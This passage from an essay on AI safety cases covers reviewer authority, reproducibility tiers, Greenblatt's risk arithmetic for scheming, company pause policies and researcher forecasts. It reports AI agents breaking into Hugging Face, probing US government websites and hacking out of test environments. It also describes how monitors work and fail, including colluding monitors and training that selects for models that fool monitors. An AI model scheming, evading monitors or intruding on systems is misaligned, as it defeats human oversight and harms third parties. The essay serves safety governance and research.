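Authority to reject a safety case would also save reviewers time. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues noticed some of the biggest gaps in Google DeepMind's case very early. They say that if they had been in closer contact with the company, they could have quickly rejected the case and asked for the missing information. Instead they spent much of their effort building their own description of the system and its hazards. A regulator that can send back an incomplete case makes the developer, who knows the answers, do that work.

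Reviewers who only check a developer's argument may also overlook dangers that the developer left out. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR instead made its own assessment of the risk from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

### Evidence that other people can check

Even a good reviewer can make mistakes, and others can't correct them without seeing the evidence. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidential inversion" in AI research. Scientists can usually rerun a routine image recognition experiment because its authors publish the code and the test set. They often can't rerun the tests behind a claim that a powerful model is safe to release, although far more depends on that claim.

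They propose that NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, require authors to list each safety claim they make, its scope and the material needed to check it. Each claim would then fall into one of three tiers:

| Tier | Who can check the material | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Ordinary scientific conclusions |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors | Strong but qualified conclusions |
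| Restricted | Nobody outside | Background only, not a claim that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release |

The third tier is the most useful part of the proposal because it removes much of the reward for unnecessary secrecy. It lets a company keep a dangerous test secret, such as one that involves real instructions for a biological weapon, but the company can't cite the result as proof that its model is safe. METR's November findings would probably belong in the second tier, since METR saw evidence that the public could not.

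A conference can impose this rule only on papers submitted to it, and companies publish their risk reports on their own websites. But regulators could apply the same principle to safety cases by disregarding evidence that no outsider has been able to examine.

A repeatable test isn't necessarily a good one. Google DeepMind released its evaluations, so other researchers could rerun them, but the reviewers mostly doubted whether the tasks showed what the model could do in real use. If Anthropic repeated its survey with the same answer choices, it might get the same result and learn just as little.

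Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, raises a more basic difficulty. When a developer publishes test results, outsiders can't confirm that it tested the model people are using, or that its record of the tests is complete. Tang compares this with operating systems, where "reproducible builds" are now the norm. Each component has a hash, a short string of characters calculated from its contents, which changes if anyone alters the component, so people can check that the software they have is the software that somebody inspected.

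An AI developer could publish a hash of the model it tested, and an auditor with access to the company's servers could check that the model in use has the same hash. The hash would also have to cover the model's instructions, tools and safeguards. Hashes could also show that nobody had edited a test record after the developer filed it. They could not reveal a failed test that the developer never recorded, which is a good reason to have an outsider observe the tests.

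## What should a developer do if no case meets the standard?

A developer can run its tests in front of outsiders, keep honest records and still find that the evidence doesn't support the claim it needs to make. In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, argued that this would probably happen with the most powerful AI systems, and that companies would build them anyway.

### The 0.25% limit

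A high-assurance safety case is one that outsiders can audit and that shows that the risk of catastrophe is very low. Greenblatt means existential catastrophe, which is human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. "Very low" means a chance below 0.25% over the life of the company. Ideally the limit would cover the entire AI industry, and companies would trade shares of it as they trade permits to pollute. A company acting alone could estimate its own share of the limit. If it expected to make up a fifth of the industry, it would allow itself a 0.05% risk from everything it ever built.

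Greenblatt guesses that typical moral views would let a company facing no outside pressure accept a 0.25% risk instead of waiting to reduce it further. About 0.7% of the world's population dies each year, and advanced AI might prevent some of those deaths, so waiting could also lead to deaths. Suppose, very generously, that AI would prevent all of them, and that a year's delay would remove the existential risk entirely. In a world of 8 billion people, 56 million would die because of the delay. Greenblatt thinks an existential catastrophe caused by AI would kill slightly less than half of humanity on average, so accepting a 0.25% risk would cause just under 10 million deaths in expectation.

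If only lives counted, going ahead would be better, even at a risk of 1%, a figure Greenblatt also has some sympathy for. A stricter limit makes sense if people care a lot about keeping control of their future or doubt that AI would save so many lives so soon.

### Why companies may not be able to meet it

Greenblatt put the chance at under 20% that companies would manage a high-assurance safety case if, within four years, they built AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every task a person can do remotely. The case would have to cover theft of the model, misalignment, and people inside the company using the AI to seize power.

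To rule out theft, a company would very likely need the highest of the five security levels defined by RAND, a research institute. That level protects a model's weights even from the most capable governments' top-priority hacking operations. Greenblatt thought no company was likely to reach it within four years, particularly without severely reducing its productivity. The main exception is a model that would cost a thief more to steal than to replace by training another.

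Misalignment is harder to measure. Greenblatt imagines that the model's design, its behaviour and experiments on deliberately misaligned models all turn out to be reassuring, which has perhaps a 15% chance of happening. Even then, Greenblatt would still put the probability of scheming at about 3%. Treating scheming as if it always led to catastrophe, the odds have to fall from 3 to 97 down to 0.25 to 99.75. The evidence needed is therefore

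(3 / 97) ÷ (0.25 / 99.75) ≈ 12.3

Greenblatt rounds this up to 13 to 1. A test would provide evidence this strong if safe models always passed it and schemers passed only one time in 13. The hidden-aim test described earlier, which a dangerous model passes half the time, would have to be run four times, and the runs would have to be independent.

The developer could instead argue that its safeguards would stop a scheming model from causing a catastrophe. A tenfold reduction would lower the risk from 3% to 0.3%, which is still slightly over the limit before counting theft or a power grab. Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that the company could not achieve a tenfold reduction without becoming totally uncompetitive, and about a 25% chance that it could not achieve a fourfold one.

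### Whose probability is it?

All these figures depend heavily on what people believed before they saw the evidence. Suppose two researchers accept the same tests as 10-to-1 evidence against scheming, and both do the arithmetic correctly. One started with a 2% probability of scheming and ends at about 0.2%, so the model passes. The other started at 20% and ends at about 2.4%, nearly ten times the limit.

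Greenblatt suggests using estimates from AI safety researchers whom companies and governments respect, such as Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Irving of AISI. This is better than letting each company choose its own starting point, but whoever picks the researchers would have a lot of influence over the result. Greenblatt doesn't think the choice of researchers would make the safety case succeed, because even experts two to four times more optimistic wouldn't expect to confidently rule out scheming.

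A model can also be probably safe even if no one can make a safety case for it. Suppose 80 of 100 companies have safe models and 20 have schemers, but all 100 models produce the same test results. Each company can then justify only an 80% chance that its model is safe, far below 99.75%. If a much better test could tell the two groups apart, 80 companies could make a strong case, though their models would be no safer than before.

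An auditable case is even harder to make, because an expert who has spent months with the evidence might be convinced that a model is safe but unable to write down an argument that other people could check.

AI systems might do much of the missing research. Greenblatt optimistically imagines a year with systems that triple the speed of research, followed by a year with systems that multiply it by ten. If delays and other difficulties wasted half the benefit, this would add about six years' worth of work. But five of those years come from the second year's systems, and the developer would first have to show that those systems weren't sabotaging the research. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* lists building an automated AI researcher and working on alignment with it among the company's main aims, so this difficulty may arise fairly soon.

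### Stopping until there is a case

A company that stops does not have to lower its standard. The best argument for stopping is that an existential catastrophe is permanent, but a company can release a delayed model later, with better evidence. Stopping at great expense might also convince governments that the danger is real. Nick Joseph, Anthropic's head of training, described such a plan in an interview. Anthropic would pause, put all its effort into safety and security, and, if that failed, tell governments and other companies that the risks were serious and imminent.

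Greenblatt expected that such a pause would have to last many years, and that the company would no longer be a frontier developer unless its competitors paused too. A company serious about pausing could publish its conditions for doing so and ask employees to hold it to them. No company had done this, which Greenblatt took as some evidence that none would pause.

Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026. Firstpost quotes a company statement citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, defends the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He felt that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work, and says Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression that it had bound itself to pause whatever others did. A commenter on the post objected that Anthropic's employees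 had described the policy as an explicit commitment in almost every conversation about it. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some outsiders now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless.

That conclusion is too strong, since a company that breaks a public promise at least has to explain itself. But a promise to stop is most useful when stopping is expensive, and that is also when a company has the most reason to rewrite it, so somebody outside the company would have to be able to enforce it.

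### Restricting the use until a weaker claim is enough

A company that can't show its model is safe for everyone to use may be able to show that it is safe for 50 monitored researchers to use with no internet access. This doesn't lower the standard, because the limit on risk stays the same and only the system and its setting change. The company gets some benefit from the model and can collect evidence before allowing wider use.

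OpenAI did something like this with Astra after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that work involving the model could continue only in more strictly isolated environments, and much of it stayed paused while engineers moved it there. Automated monitors check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more thorough systems. When those systems find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

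These precautions are expensive, but OpenAI hasn't said how much risk remains with them in place. The monitoring also has known weaknesses. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon, quoted by Mowshowitz, points out that monitoring software sometimes goes down and that people who see too many false alarms stop looking. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked what happens to a training run after the monitors catch an agent hacking. If the company discards that attempt and continues, it may be selecting for models better at fooling the monitors. OpenAI's Micah Carroll replied that the company was trying to be careful about this and was still working out the details.

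Restrictions also do little to prevent theft, because a spy can steal a model that has only 50 users. And if those 50 people use it to write security software or train its successor, the model's mistakes could affect everyone.

### Going ahead and publishing the risk

A company could also admit that it has no adequate case, publish its best estimate of the risk and continue. One argument for this is that it encourages honesty. Greenblatt shares Leveson's worry that writing a safety case biases its authors, while researchers writing a risk report can say that the danger is 5%. Because experts disagree so much about the danger, Greenblatt thinks companies help more by publishing evidence than by arguing for a conclusion. A company that will continue whatever its safety case shows is doing risk analysis anyway.

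Anthropic has largely taken this approach. Its policy now combines recommendations for the whole industry with a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and some external review. Anthropic has also given its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve the choice of reviewers. In its August report, Anthropic still supports its conclusions with a structured argument, which has eight main claims about misalignment. But it also lists ways it could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than it believes, or dangerous abilities appearing suddenly as models grow. The report also includes a review by Claude, which isn't independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

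According to Constantin, Anthropic admitted in the same report that its filters against help with biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors, over about 11 months. Anthropic also downgraded a verdict it had given in February. A company trying only to persuade readers that its models were safe would have been tempted to leave this out.

Google DeepMind has published both its framework and the safety case about scheming by Gemini 2.5 Pro. That safety case covers only one of the three dangers that Greenblatt says a full case must address.

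Publishing a risk doesn't make it acceptable. If a chemical company announced that its plant had a 5% chance of poisoning a city, the city would still want the plant closed. By itself, this option replaces the safety standard with a duty to inform people. A company could restore the standard by saying in advance what risk estimate would make it stop, and giving someone else the power to enforce that limit.

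### Going ahead because less careful rivals would lead

Greenblatt doesn't think a notably responsible company should always pause when it can't make a safety case, because other companies would carry on without it. Anthropic later gave much the same reason. Greenblatt adds that such a company could use its own powerful models to reduce the risk from other companies' systems.

Some invented numbers show what this argument depends on. Suppose the chance of an existential catastrophe is 8% if the careful company stays in the lead, 10% if it stops and its rivals continue, and 0.25% if everyone waits until they can meet Greenblatt's limit. If stopping has a probability p of persuading everyone else to stop, the risk after stopping is

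10% − 9.75% × p

This is below 8% when p is more than about 21%. So a company should stop if it has a fair chance of starting a general pause, and continue if it has almost no influence on its rivals. If the company has overestimated how much its lead reduces the risk, and the risk with it in the lead is 9.5%, it should stop even if the chance of persuading the others is only a little over 5%.

The company making these estimates benefits if they support continuing, as with Anthropic's version of the argument. Greenblatt expects the leaders of less responsible companies to reason the same way about themselves. Greenblatt also says competition will force responsible companies to behave much like the others, spending only a little time on delays and at most a moderate share of their resources on safety. If that is right, having the careful company in front may not help much.

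This option compares outcomes instead of applying the standard. The 8% is 32 times Greenblatt's limit. The comparison shows only that another outcome would be worse. A company can reasonably make this argument, but it should not then describe its model as safe.

Critics of Anthropic think it has accepted too much risk. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a statement about the company's risk-taking signed by more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates. The statement came out in November, the day before Anthropic sold shares to the public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The sale gives more people a financial interest in the company's belief that it should keep going, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic is wrong about its rivals.

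### How the forecast has held up

No company has yet built AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything, so nobody can check Greenblatt's main forecast yet. The expectation that companies would not stop is easier to check against events.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, partly to collect more evidence of alignment. It paused training again in September, after its agents behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It expected to pause again as other problems came up.

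These pauses are better than Greenblatt's argument would suggest, but they don't contradict it. Greenblatt had conceded that some companies would hold back if someone caught a model in the act of misbehaving, and OpenAI's models had just attacked another company. The August pause in training lasted two weeks, while Greenblatt thought a safety case might take years. OpenAI's condition for resuming was also easier to meet than a safety case, since a company can be confident that it has added safeguards without knowing that they are good enough.

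OpenAI also had selfish reasons to pause. Mowshowitz quotes Joshua Saxe's view that a company gains nothing by training models that hack their way out of test environments and expose it to lawsuits. Mowshowitz still gives the company some credit, arguing that companies have to start with precautions that are cheap or even profitable. That seems fair, but it leaves open whether OpenAI would stop a model that was making money and had done nothing obviously wrong.

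Greenblatt's view of coordination is more clearly out of date. In early 2025, few companies had said that slowing down might ever be a good idea, and hardly any had shown interest in doing it together. By September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asking for an exemption from US competition law so that companies could agree to slow down (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the call and then said that companies needn't wait for an exemption or a new law. He said OpenAI now writes "explicit safety cases" before training runs that it expects to increase capability significantly (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman: OpenAI won't wait for Congress to slow AI down*). Two weeks later, OpenAI's guidelines described full safety cases as an aspiration, so the ones it writes now presumably fall short of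 the standard in older industries.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* went further on 30 November, proposing a series of capability thresholds at which developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before continuing. The first check would focus on how well people can monitor the model. Developers would judge when a model had reached a threshold partly by its perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text.

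If every leading company followed such a rule, stopping would no longer mean falling behind, and the argument about careless rivals would be much weaker. But *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the proposal specifies neither the first threshold nor the evidence a developer would need to pass, so companies could sign it and still disagree about whether any of them had to stop. Governments may not help much either. President Trump agreed with China's leader in September to coordinate on AI safety, but then told reporters the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to Condon.

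### Will convincing cases be ready in time?

In January 2026 Jan Wehner published several researchers' views on this question, drawn from emails and their existing work. The sample was too small to be a poll, but the researchers broadly agreed that companies can already make useful safety cases about some dangers and are years away from making them about the worst ones.

Joshua Clymer, who led the 2024 work on the four families of argument, is the most optimistic. Clymer thinks the companies could already give high assurance against people misusing models to make chemical or biological weapons. Skilled contractors had spent thousands of hours attacking Anthropic's safeguards, and the company could watch black markets for ways around them. For extinction-level threats from AI far more capable than people, Clymer doesn't expect high assurance for at least five years, because scientists disagree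 about how to justify such a claim and can't safely learn by trial and error.

Clymer thinks developers could become more than 90% confident, and perhaps more than 95%, after a couple of years of careful research. They would start with an AI system they had good reason to trust on a limited range of tasks. That system would help build and check a slightly more capable one, which would do the same for the next, until one was superintelligent. Nobody would need to understand the superintelligent system directly, as long as each system's check of its successor was correct.

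Mistakes accumulate along the chain. Ten handovers, each with an independent 1% chance of going wrong, would have about a 90% chance of all succeeding. To meet Greenblatt's limit, each of the ten would need a failure rate of about 1 in 4,000. Clymer's 95% would be a remarkable achievement, but unless people could survive a failure, it would leave 20 times as much doubt as Greenblatt would allow.

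Lucas Teixeira and colleagues think progress depends on a basic science of AI that doesn't exist yet, which would give developers well-founded assumptions and let them measure their uncertainty. Shah and colleagues warn that an AI monitor might collude with the model it is supposed to watch. An anonymous expert said that a case for a general-purpose model has to cover a huge range of uses, and that it is hard to say how confident anyone should be in the case.

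They disagreed more about what to do in the meantime. The anonymous expert would probably make safety cases a major focus of AI governance, because companies want to release systems that may be unsafe and should have to argue that the systems are safe. Clymer prefers risk reports for now, since they take less work and lawmakers are more likely to accept them. Shlegeris thinks researchers spend far too much time on situations in which companies are willing to make serious sacrifices for safety. Greenblatt would prioritize tests that could produce clear evidence of danger, and worries that some researchers are building tests that could help support a safety case but wouldn't change anyone's plans if a model failed them.
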